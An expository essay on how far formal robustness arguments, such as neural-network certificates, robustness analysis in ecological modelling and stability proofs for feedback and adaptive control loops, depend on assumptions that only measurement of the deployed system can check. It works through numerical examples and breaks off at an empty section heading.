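# Testing the Assumptions Behind Formal Robustness Arguments for Deployed AI Systems

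## What a formal robustness argument claims

A formal robustness argument is a proof or calculation that a system keeps some property whenever stated assumptions hold. Control engineers make such arguments about feedback loops. For about a decade, machine learning researchers have made them about neural networks, because a change to an image or sound recording that no person would notice can alter a network's answer. Failing to find such a change doesn't prove that none exists, and better searches have broken many defences that looked solid. A proof, by contrast, covers every change up to a stated size.

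*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks whose design allows such proofs, gives the example of a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. For this photograph, one of the tutorial's classifiers has a certified radius of about 0.24, which means that no change smaller than 0.24 alters its answer. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). The size of a change is the distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. If the numbers run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, as is standard in computer vision, a change within the radius can move one number by 61 steps or brighten the whole image by one step, but brightening it by two steps exceeds the radius.

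The tutorial compares the certified network with an ordinary one, a ResNet-56. Both networks score each class and choose the one with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, and it measures how close the network is to failing. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on this photograph, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to erase it. The certified network's margin, calculated from its certified radius, is only about 0.34, but erasing it takes a change at least three times as large. A margin guarantees a distance only when someone has proved a limit on how fast the scores can change, and that limit depends on facts about the network.

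### The "if" in front of the guarantee

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write a guarantee of this sort as a conditional:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′)

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is an altered version, ε is the radius and F is the classifier. If the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, F gives both the same answer. The formula does not cover larger distances.

A second "if" stands outside the formula. To derive that line, the proof uses facts about the network that the line itself does not mention. Written out, the argument has this shape:

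If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then for every x′ within ε of x, F(x′) = F(x).

Each A is an assumption, a statement about the system or its surroundings that the proof uses but does not establish. A correct proof shows that the whole conditional is true. If an assumption is false, the conditional is still true, but no one can infer from it whether the answer will hold. A defeating condition is a situation in which an assumption is false and the property can fail, though it need not. For example, brightening the photograph by two steps takes it beyond the certified radius, but the classifier may well give the same answer, since the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different answer.

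The property that survives the change, here the classifier's answer, is the robust property. A perturbation is a change to an input, a parameter or the system's dynamics, measured from a reference case, which in this example is the unaltered photograph. All the perturbations that the argument covers make up the perturbation set. A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a size ε, and either establishes that no perturbation up to that size changes the answer or returns "unknown". Its positive verdict is a certificate. (Brau and colleagues use the word for the radius itself. Little hangs on the difference, because a radius of 0.24 amounts to a positive verdict for every size up to 0.24.)

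*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms for two properties of a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues point out that a program is complete if it attacks the network in search of an adversarial perturbation (one that a person or a search picks to make the system fail) and reports "robust" when it finds none, because no attack can find a perturbation that doesn't exist. Such a program is not sound, because attacks can miss perturbations that do exist. A guarantee requires soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier can still provide guarantees, but it leaves some robust inputs uncertified.

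*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives recent figures for how many images can be certified. Its classifier gets 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images right, and 81.7% are both right and certified at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and much harder to classify, the best results at the same radius are 57.0% right and 41.2% both right and certified. The 11-point gap on CIFAR-10 represents images that the classifier gets right but that have no certificate at that radius. Some of these must be close to inputs that the classifier labels differently, and others may only be hard to certify, but the percentages do not separate the two groups.

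A claim of soundness must also be about a specific object. The verified model is the mathematical object that the proof is about, here a function from 3,072 real numbers to ten scores. The deployed system is the program, hardware, data and surroundings in which the classifier runs.

### Robust in what respect, and to what

The word "robust" means very little when people apply it to a classifier without further detail. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term in machine learning, argue that robustness is a relation between a target, which stays stable, and a modifier, which changes. A robustness claim can be assessed only once both are named. A domain and a tolerance then make the claim precise. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In their definition, a target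 T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, when setting M to any value in D moves T by no more than α. "Setting" is meant causally, so the definition concerns what would happen if somebody intervened, whether or not anybody does.

For the photograph, the target is the classifier's answer, the modifier is the 3,072 numbers, the domain is every image within 0.24, and the tolerance is zero. A claim about how the lighting in a room affects the share of correct answers in daily use has a different target and modifier, and the certificate is not evidence for or against it. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. This could have happened even if every development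 image had a certificate like the CIFAR-10 one.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the definition to models in production. They define the target as predictive performance and the modifier as the input data, and leave each application to specify the domain and the tolerance. By that standard, the certificate for one photograph is not a claim about the robustness of the classifier in use. The percentages from Hu and colleagues come closer to one because they average over a test set, but they apply in production only if production images resemble the test images.

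The definition has consequences that are easy to miss in everyday talk of robustness. Every change in the domain counts equally, so a single change that causes a failure makes the claim false, however unlikely that change is. The user chooses the domain, and a narrow choice makes the claim easy to satisfy. Robustness can also be undesirable. Freiesleben and Grote cite work on saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image drove a network's answer. Some of these maps were robust to the specifics of the network, which is a flaw in a tool meant to explain that network.

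Freiesleben and Grote's account considers how one model responds to many changes, whereas robustness analysis in Michael Weisberg's sense looks for a result that many different models share. More importantly here, they defend a causal reading of robustness over a purely mathematical one, on the ground that people run models on physical machines and intervene on those machines. A proof is about a mathematical function, so applying its result to a machine that someone uses for a job requires five kinds of assumptions.

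### Five kinds of assumption

A formal robustness argument claims that the system has the structure that the proof describes. The certificate for the photograph depends on a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. Standard attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind current language models, have no such limit, so the theorem does not apply to them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. A less obvious failure affects networks whose training only pushes the weights towards the form that the theorem requires. The weights end up close to that form but don't quite reach it, so a radius calculated as if they had can be too large.

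A formal robustness argument assumes that the perturbations that occur stay inside the perturbation set, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. Cullen and colleagues note that rotating or shifting an image will usually take it outside a set of this kind, even though a person still sees the same object. The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an attacker limits the largest change to any single number instead of the overall distance. By Cullen and colleagues' conversion, a radius of 0.24 for the photograph then covers all such attacks only if they change each number by at most about 1.1 of its 255 steps. The certificate does not rule out an adversarial perturbation just beyond that limit, but this does not prove that one exists.

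The argument assumes that the program computes the same outputs as the verified model. But the model uses real numbers, while the program rounds them, a difference that Szász and colleagues treat as part of the implementation gap. Programming mistakes can also break the assumption, including mistakes in the program that issues the certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, took a classifier of handwritten digits with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, two changes that cancel out. A bug in a published certifier, rather than a flaw in the theorem behind it, then made it compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier passed 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and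 colleagues found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had passed as robust.

A formal robustness argument assumes that the property it proves is the one people need. A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, but a wrong answer can also be stable. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives every image the same answer with the same confidence. Every image gets a certificate, yet the classifier is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that an input is genuine.

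A certificate that a classifier will keep its correct answer can cover altered inputs for which that answer is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier certified against unusually large changes. For 87% of test images, it provably kept the correct answer when every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The researchers altered images within that limit and asked people to label them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The disagreements arose because the classifier kept its original answer, as the proof required, after the digit had changed.

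This failure requires a large perturbation set. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a distance of 19, compared with the 0.14 in the figures from Hu and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect the problem to reach photographs only once classifiers become strongly robust on them. Stable wrong answers can occur without that progress. The best ImageNet classifier in *LipNeXt* at a radius of 0.14 is wrong on 43% of test images, and some of those wrong answers could have certificates.

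The argument also assumes that no relevant condition is missing from its list. A missing condition is one that nobody wrote down, unlike the stated range of changes that a rotated image exceeds. The certificate for the photograph concerns changes to the input after training, but Cullen and colleagues list other kinds of attack, including backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model for later use. An analyst who asks only how far the pixels can move may never ask who had access to the training data. The certificate can even add a condition, because an attacker who can read the certified radii learns where not to look for adversarial perturbations and so searches faster. Users can also be a source of missing conditions. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model of loan default that started out fair across social groups but became unfair within months, as more privileged applicants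 learned to game it. A single incident can involve several kinds of assumption. For instance, a backdoor that responds to a large sticker also takes the image outside the perturbation set. But an omission differs from the other failures in that no line of the proof corresponds to it, so checking the proof line by line will not reveal it.

A formal robustness argument can come with a careful list of everything that would invalidate it and still not show whether any of those conditions holds where the system runs. How far the argument can replace a test depends on which of these five kinds of assumption can be settled by analysis and which need a measurement on the deployed system.

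## What a list of defeating conditions shows without a test

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much researchers can learn about the world by analysing models, often with examples from ecology. Engineers who send a satellite to another planet can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how much a simplification will distort their predictions. Population biologists have no such theory. They build several simplified models of the same phenomenon and have to decide which results to believe. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed looking for results that the models share despite their different simplifications. He described the truth as "the intersection of independent lies" and called these shared results robust theorems.

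Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) turned this proposal into a four-step procedure. First, a modeller checks whether a group of similar but distinct models all predict the same result. Second, the modeller looks for the structure that the models share and that produces the result in each of them. Sometimes this is literally the same piece of mathematics, but when the models use different mathematical frameworks, the modeller may have to rely on judgement. The structure and the result form a conditional: ceteris paribus (other things being equal), if the structure is present, the result follows. Third, the modeller interprets this mathematical conditional as a description of something in the world, for example by deciding which features of a field the terms of an equation stand for. Finally, the modeller uses stability analysis, varying the situation that the models describe to find out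 what breaks the link between structure and result.

The words "ceteris paribus" stand in for the defeating conditions. Weisberg suggests that stability analysis may eventually let a modeller replace those words with a list of the specific conditions that break the link. A theorem with such a list would resemble the certificate for the CIFAR-10 photograph with all its assumptions written out. But he does not think the list settles whether the theorem applies to a given case. To predict or explain a real event, a modeller also has to know that the structure is present and that nothing else is overriding it. He considers empirical investigation the most reliable way to find out.

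### The Volterra principle in numbers

Weisberg's main example starts from a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently. V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a measures how readily predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey caught, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Their averages over time are the values at which neither population changes, which are r/a for the predators and m/(ab) for the prey. The average number of prey therefore does not depend on how fast the prey multiply.

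Suppose r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.4. The averages are then 10 predators and 8 prey. A farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species. Weisberg represents this as a lower growth rate for the prey and a higher death rate for the predators, so let r fall to 0.8 and m rise to 0.6. The new averages are 8 predators and 12 prey. The pesticide raises the average number of prey by half, although it kills them, because it also kills the animals that eat them. The Volterra principle states this result generally, that a general pesticide increases the prey and decreases the predators.

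Because no real field can feed an unlimited number of prey, Weisberg's second model adds a carrying capacity K, the largest number of prey the field can support, and the growth term rV becomes r(1 − V/K)V. The original cycles die away and the populations settle at fixed values, still m/(ab) for the prey but now (r/a)(1 − m/(abK)) for the predators. With K = 20, the pesticide reduces the predators from 6 to 3.2 and increases the prey from 8 to 12, so the principle still holds. Weisberg reports that it also holds in a third model, in which each predator can catch only a limited number of prey.

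The second model also contains a threshold, which he does not discuss. The formula gives a positive number of predators only if K is greater than m/(ab), which is 8 with these numbers. With 8 prey, the predators' births just balance their deaths, so if the field can hold only 7 prey (K = 7), the predators die out with or without the pesticide. The prey then stay at 7, and the principle fails because spraying cannot increase them.

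Weisberg's own check would miss this failure if someone applied it mechanically. He compares the ratio of predators to prey with and without the pesticide, and the principle requires the pesticide to lower the ratio. At K = 7, the formula gives a ratio of −0.18 without the pesticide and −0.48 with it. The ratio falls, but only because the formula now gives a negative number of predators, which a person has to recognize as impossible.

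The third step, interpretation, can also move the threshold. A pesticide might slow the prey's growth, as in Weisberg's version, or it might add deaths at a rate of 0.2 per animal. These effects are equivalent in the first model, because only growth minus deaths matters. They differ once the model includes a carrying capacity, K. If no predators are left, prey with slower growth still reach K, but the extra deaths hold them at 0.8K.

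| Carrying capacity | Prey before spraying | Prey after, if the pesticide slows growth | Prey after, if the pesticide adds deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.6 |

If the pesticide adds deaths, the principle holds only when K exceeds 10, compared with 8 in the other version. At K = 9 the two versions therefore give different predictions about whether spraying increases the prey. Which version is right depends on what the chemical does to the animals, which the equations don't specify.

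Weisberg recognises that people tend to use robustness analysis where data are hard to get. In such cases he asks how often the structure occurs in systems of the relevant kind, and how equal other things have to be for it to produce the result. He thinks observation is the best way to answer the first question, but that models can help, because if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the structure, the phenomenon very probably contains it too. This is the weakest step in his account, because the variety of the models depends on what the modellers thought of varying. None of the three models above, for instance, includes prey arriving from a neighbouring field. Stability analysis can answer the second question, and here the answer is that K must exceed 8. But a farmer who knows this requirement still doesn't know whether the field meets it. Weisberg himself describes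 this approach as not completely reliable.

### Whether agreement among models is evidence

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, had already objected that agreement among models is not evidence at all. In Weisberg's account of their argument, if a modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, anything that follows from all of them must be true. If the modeller knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way, the fact that a result follows from every model is no reason to believe it, because the agreement may reflect only something that the models have in common. Modellers use robustness analysis because all their models are simplifications, so it seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

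In *Robustness analysis*, a review of the dispute, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) illustrate the objection with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Members of two groups move around a checkerboard depending on how many of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces separate neighbourhoods. Suppose a result holds in every version of the model tried, and the versions differ only in how far the agents can see across the board. We can safely conclude that the result holds in a real city only if one of those versions is the correct model of that city.

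The predator-prey example shows the same thing. In the first model, the Volterra principle holds for every positive value of r, a, b and m. A modeller could try a million combinations of these values, find the principle every time, and still be wrong about a field with room for only 7 prey, because the model always assumes that the field can hold any number of prey.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) stands by the claim that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly lead to it, but denies that he meant this to replace observation. In passages that Weisberg quotes, he explains that researchers use observation to choose the core model and its plausible variations, and again to test the predictions. They look for robust theorems to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Levins adds that scientists use the same theoretical result in different ways.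 They may apply it to a particular object, or claim only that it holds "if nothing else interferes", sometimes with a further argument that nothing does interfere enough to matter. They may also claim only that a process pushes in a certain direction, without predicting the outcome. When nobody knows K, the Volterra principle is a claim about what happens if nothing else interferes, so advice to a particular farmer needs the further argument that nothing interferes enough to matter.

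Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models. He answers that robustness analysis identifies theorems worth believing, but the reason to believe them comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can adequately represent a certain kind of phenomenon. Suppose a biologist watches a population for 20 generations and finds that it follows the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the population nears its carrying capacity. It is reasonable but risky to predict that the population will keep following the curve. It is much safer to claim that if the population keeps growing logistically, the logistic model will predict its size. Past success with such equations supports this second claim, and Weisberg thinks robust theorems get their support in the same way.

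This is a good defence of the conditional, but it doesn't support the "if" part. Past success with population equations is a reason to think that prey in a field with K = 7 will behave as the second model predicts, but not that a particular field has K = 20. In his conclusion, Weisberg himself requires anyone who applies a robust theorem to argue separately that the structure is present and that nothing is interfering with it.

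The later dispute has mostly been about how much confidence to place in the conditional itself. Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness analysis on its own is not evidence that a result is true of the world. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms and that models are rarely independent enough for their agreement to count. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni answered both arguments in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). Houkes and colleagues summarise the reply as follows. Many false assumptions in a model serve only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives changes to these assumptions, there is more reason to trust the inference, provided that the remaining assumptions are reasonably realistic, which takes empirical evidence to establish.

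Agreement between models is not independent evidence for a result if modellers keep only the models that agree. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later rebuilt the predator-prey system as a simulation of individual animals and found the Volterra principle there too. The simulation and the equations have little mathematics in common, so their agreement would otherwise look like strong support. But Houkes and Vaesen had pointed out, in a paper that the review describes, that a simulation without the principle had been rejected in favour of a more sophisticated one that had it.

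Other philosophers are more optimistic. Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* argues that agreement among models can confirm a result, and that the degree of confirmation depends on the same factors as for agreement among experiments. Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that each new derivation can rule out a rival explanation of the result, such as that an unrealistic assumption produced it. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of that account when the agreement is among models. Brian McLoone, with Orzack and Sober, raised a new objection in 2025. The fact that a result follows from a model is a logical truth, and standard probability theory assigns logical truths a probability of 1 from the start, so learning one cannot make anything more probable.

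In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen replies that this holds only for a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every assumption. Real modellers learn by doing derivations, and he proposes two rules for revising their beliefs as they do. When they derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed. When they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should become less confident that it is needed, or conclude that it isn't.

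Lehtinen applies the rules to the Volterra principle. The core assumption is that predators and prey affect each other's growth in opposite directions. Early derivations also assumed that prey cannot take cover, but later ones allowed cover and still produced the principle. The assumption about cover is therefore unnecessary, and modellers can be more confident that the result depends on the remaining assumptions. Lehtinen adds that they learn very little if they never thought the discarded assumption mattered. He calls the gain in confidence non-empirical confirmation, because no observation has made the result itself more likely.

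Lehtinen has to bring in observations to get empirical confirmation. His example is a family of climate models that share the effect of rising carbon dioxide but differ in other ways, such as how they represent clouds. The models yield past temperatures, which scientists can compare with measurements, and projections of future ones. If both results stay the same when the representation of clouds changes, there is reason to think that both depend on the same components, and the past measurements then lend some indirect support to the projection. A false assumption that every model shares could still be responsible for both results. In an earlier version of the paper, Lehtinen concluded that such incremental, indirect confirmation may never be very strong. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, had already observed that high confidence would require showing that the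 result is independent of every false assumption.

Even if Lehtinen is right on every point, his first rule concerns which assumptions a derivation needs. But someone who wants to rely on a formal robustness argument needs to know whether the assumptions together are enough and whether they are true of the system in question. His second rule is more useful for that purpose because it covers assumptions that turn out not to matter. The two sides have little to disagree about here, since deriving a result without an assumption proves that the assumption isn't necessary for it.

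### Showing that a condition is harmless and showing that it is absent

Let C stand for the assumptions that an analyst keeps, A for one that is in doubt, and R for the robust property. The analyst may be able to prove two conditionals:

If C and A, then R.

If C and not A, then R.

Together they imply that if C holds, R holds. A can then be false without harm, so it can come off the list and nobody has to test for it. For example, the certificate for the photograph means that the classifier's owner does not need to find out whether the camera ever brightens an image by one step. This helps, and it may help a great deal when an assumption is difficult or impossible to check.

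The second conditional is harder to establish than it seems, because an assumption can usually be false in many ways and a derivation that replaces it with one alternative covers only that alternative. For example, some or all of the prey might take cover, in dense grass or underground, and a model of one kind of cover does not automatically apply to the others. Conditions that are harmless separately can also defeat the principle in combination. In the table, a pesticide that adds deaths instead of slowing growth makes no difference when the field has no limit, and a limit of 9 does not defeat the principle when the pesticide slows growth. With both changes, however, the prey decrease. An analyst who checked each change alone would have crossed both off the list. Weisberg notes that modellers typically carry out stability analysis along as many dimensions as possible, and this example shows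 why they also need to vary the conditions in combination.

Analysis cannot show that a harmful condition is absent. Suppose two fields have the same r, a, b and m, but K is 20 in one and 7 in the other. Every equation in the second model is true of both fields, and so is the theorem that predators survive only if K exceeds 8. Anything derived from these statements is also true of both fields, so someone has to go and count to find out which field is which. More analysis can make the threshold more exact or add other thresholds to the list, but those results will also be true of both fields.

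Assumptions about the verified model itself are an exception, because an analyst can check them by examining the mathematical object alone. With a network's weights, the analyst can calculate whether they have the exact form that a theorem requires. If they do, the corresponding defeating condition is absent from the verified model. Finding out whether the deployed program uses those weights, and computes with them what the model computes, still requires examining the deployed system.

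Analysis cannot replace the count, but it can make the count much easier. The farmer only needs to know whether K is above 8, so a rough estimate of 20 is good enough. An estimate of 9 is too close to the threshold, which itself depends on measurements. If m is 10% higher than the farmer thinks and a and b are each 10% lower, the threshold rises from 8 to about 10.9.

Sometimes the analysis identifies an easier observation to make. In the second model, predators cannot persist unless K exceeds m/(ab), so a farmer who has seen a stable predator population for many years can infer that K is above this threshold without estimating either number. The inference still depends on the farmer's observation and on the model being right about that field. It is also not enough if the pesticide adds deaths, because with the original numbers predators can live in a field with K = 9, where spraying would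 reduce the prey.

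## How stability analysis finds what a system can withstand

Control engineers can often calculate exactly how much lag, delay or extra gain a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable. They still have to find out how much of each the equipment contains.

Suppose a pump keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Let x be the error in the level, in centimetres. The controller measures x and runs the pump so that the level moves back at 2 centimetres per second for each centimetre of error:

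dx/dt = −2x

This is feedback, because the controller's action depends on the quantity it acts on. The number 2 is the feedback gain. Engineers call the tank an integrator, because its level accumulates inflow minus outflow, and write it as 1/s. The state x = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning the system stays there if nothing disturbs it. An equilibrium is stable if a small push causes only a small departure, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to the equilibrium. In this tank, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to 1.4 centimetres after one second and 0.2 after two.

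The robust property is that the level returns to its equilibrium. The perturbations are changes to the loop itself, such as a stronger pump or a slower sensor.

### A quantity that must fall

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. An engineer looks for a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every path the system can take. V works like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the height keeps falling, the ball must end up at the bottom.

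V = x² works for the tank. Its rate of change is 2x times dx/dt, or −4x², which is negative unless x is zero. With a gain of k instead of 2, the rate is −2kx², so the level returns for any positive gain. The gain can also vary while the pump runs, as long as it stays above some positive minimum.

Real pumps take time to respond. Suppose the pump has a lag with time constant T, meaning that it covers about 63% of a sudden change in its command within T seconds. If y is the rate at which the pump is actually correcting the level, the equations become:

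dx/dt = −y

T dy/dt = 2x − y

Now x² no longer falls along every path, because the pump is still running when the level reaches its target and pushes the level past it. But the function V = x² + (T/2)y² works, because its rate of change is −y², so it never rises. It can stop falling only for an instant when y is zero, since any remaining error starts the pump again. The proof holds for every T, so the loop is stable with one lag of any size.

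The method tests a candidate V against the equations of motion. If V passes, this proves stability for those equations. If V fails, the test is inconclusive, because a different V may work, as it did here.

Suppose the level sensor is slow too, with the same time constant as the pump. For a loop as simple as this, engineers can calculate the exact limit directly. The error is a sum of terms that grow or decay like e^(st), where s solves

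T²s³ + 2Ts² + s + 2 = 0

The level returns only if every solution s has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, that happens exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here 2T must exceed 2T², so T must be below 1 second. When T is exactly 1 second, the level swings forever with a period of about 6.3 seconds, and for larger T the swings grow.

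The loop can also tolerate only a limited pure delay, such as one from a sensor that reports the right level but late. An oscillation at 2 radians per second, or one cycle every 3.14 seconds, passes through the loop at full strength. The integrator already delays it by a quarter of a cycle. If the pure delay adds another quarter, or 0.785 seconds, each correction pushes the level the wrong way. Any longer delay makes the loop unstable.

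### A loop gain that stays below 1

Lyapunov's method, as used above, requires an equation for each extra piece of equipment, while the small-gain condition covers a set of perturbations at once and requires only their size.

The engineer writes the real equipment as the model multiplied by 1 + E, where E is the model's relative error. E depends on frequency, because a slow pump follows slow commands well and fast ones badly. The engineer then supplies a weight W(ω), which is an upper limit on the size of E at each frequency ω. The rest of the loop carries any signal that E produces back to where it started, and changes its size on the way. For the tank, the loop multiplies that size by 2/√(ω² + 4). The condition is

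W(ω) × 2/√(ω² + 4) < 1 at every frequency ω

A signal that shrinks on every trip around the loop dies out. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the general form of this condition. It assumes that the loop is stable without the error E, that E is stable, and that W is an upper limit on the size of E.

For one lag, the product on the left peaks at 2T/(1 + 2T), which is below 1 for every T. The condition therefore confirms the Lyapunov proof. Its other verdicts on the tank do not always match the exact limits:

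| Change to the loop | Exact limit | Limit from the small-gain condition |
|---|---|---|
| A different gain | Any positive gain | Any gain between 0 and 4 |
| One lag | None | None |
| Two equal lags | Below 1 second each | Below 1 second each |
| A pure delay | Below 0.785 seconds | Below 0.739 seconds |

Any loop that meets the condition is stable, but some stable loops do not meet it. For example, a tank with a delay of 0.75 seconds is stable but fails the condition, which is based on the size of E and not its timing. When the condition fails, some perturbation of the permitted size would destabilise the loop, but the equipment may be unable to produce that perturbation. LibreTexts warns that the results can be very conservative when an engineer knows more about the error than its size, such as that two separate errors enter at different points.

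In return, the condition covers every stable perturbation within W, including those nobody thought to name, which is an advantage over a list of lags and delays. But the difficulty is then choosing W, and only data from the equipment can show whether it is large enough.

Engineers often summarise these limits as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the delay margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate. With a gain of k, the tank tolerates two equal lags of up to 2/k seconds each, or a delay of up to 1.57/k seconds. With a higher gain, the loop corrects errors faster but tolerates less lag or delay. If the pump and sensor each have a lag of 0.1 seconds, the gain can rise only to 20.

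Changes can do harm in combination, as with the pesticide and the carrying capacity. A single 1-second lag is harmless by itself, but it cuts the longest tolerable delay from 0.785 seconds to 0.54. Finding out which lags and delays the loop contains requires measuring the pump and the sensor.

### The adaptive controllers that had proofs

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, so its margins change too. Engineers wanted such controllers for equipment whose behaviour they did not know in advance, such as aircraft at unusual speeds. But Nguyen notes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that instability of adaptive control contributed to the crash of a NASA X-15 hypersonic aircraft in the 1960s.

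By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable from any starting state. The proofs shared a restrictive assumption about the plant, which is the equipment under control. They required an upper bound on the plant's number of poles, the values of s that describe how its own motions grow or decay. Each simple lag adds one pole. The proofs also required the exact difference between the number of poles and the number of zeros, the values of s at which the plant blocks a signal. For the simplest algorithm, the proof used this knowledge to guarantee that a certain part of the loop never delayed a signal by more than a quarter of a cycle.

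Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when that assumption is false. Their plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor, which the designer knows about, is a lag of 1 second that doubles a steady input. The second is the unmodelled dynamics, which behave much like two extra lags of about a fifteenth of a second each.

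The controller sends the plant the input k₁y + k₂r, where y is the measured output and r is the command. A reference model, 3/(s + 3), produces the output yₘ that the designer would like to see. Both gains adapt according to the remaining error:

dk₁/dt = y(yₘ − y)

dk₂/dt = r(yₘ − y)

If the plant had only its first factor, k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5 would reproduce the reference model exactly, and making k₁ more negative could never destabilise the loop. With the second factor included, the test for cubics shows that the loop becomes unstable when k₁ falls below about −17. The tank with two extra lags had the same problem, but here the controller sets the gain.

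Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at −0.65 and 1.14, which would be safe if they stayed there. The results depended on the command and on disturbances in the measured output:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
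| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays a signal by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the controller's corrections reinforce the oscillation they should remove. At 8 radians per second, the delay is only 133 degrees, and a command at that frequency does no harm in the simulation.

A disturbance at 8 radians per second does harm in another way. It appears in the output y and, with the opposite sign, in the error yₘ − y. The rule that updates k₁ multiplies these two signals. The product of an oscillation and its negative is never positive, so the controller keeps adding small negative amounts to k₁. The output looks acceptable for a long time while k₁ drifts towards the value at which the loop becomes unstable.

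Rohrs and colleagues report that the time taken to destabilise the loop is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If a disturbance of 0.5 takes 500 seconds to destabilise the loop, one of 0.005 would take about 58 days, so a short test would not reveal the problem.

It is harder to judge how worrying this was in practice. In his 1982 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs plotted runs with disturbances of a few millionths. In a 1983 version of the article, Rohrs and colleagues used 0.5 and 3.0 instead, and thanked Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for pointing out errors in the earlier simulation results. A disturbance of 0.5 is a quarter of the command of 2.0, which is not small. The claim that tiny disturbances are also dangerous rests mainly on the drift argument, which is convincing for this algorithm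 as long as the disturbance persists and nothing else holds the gains in place.

Rohrs and colleagues also softened their conclusion. According to the thesis, practical designs would become unstable "with a high probability." By 1985, they accepted the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

The simulations violated an assumption that the papers had stated openly, so they did not refute the proofs. They showed that even a modest violation could be disastrous. Because the simulations did not test physical equipment, their relevance to real plants depended on the premise that every real plant has unmodelled dynamics, which came from engineering experience.

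### Keeping the gains in bounds

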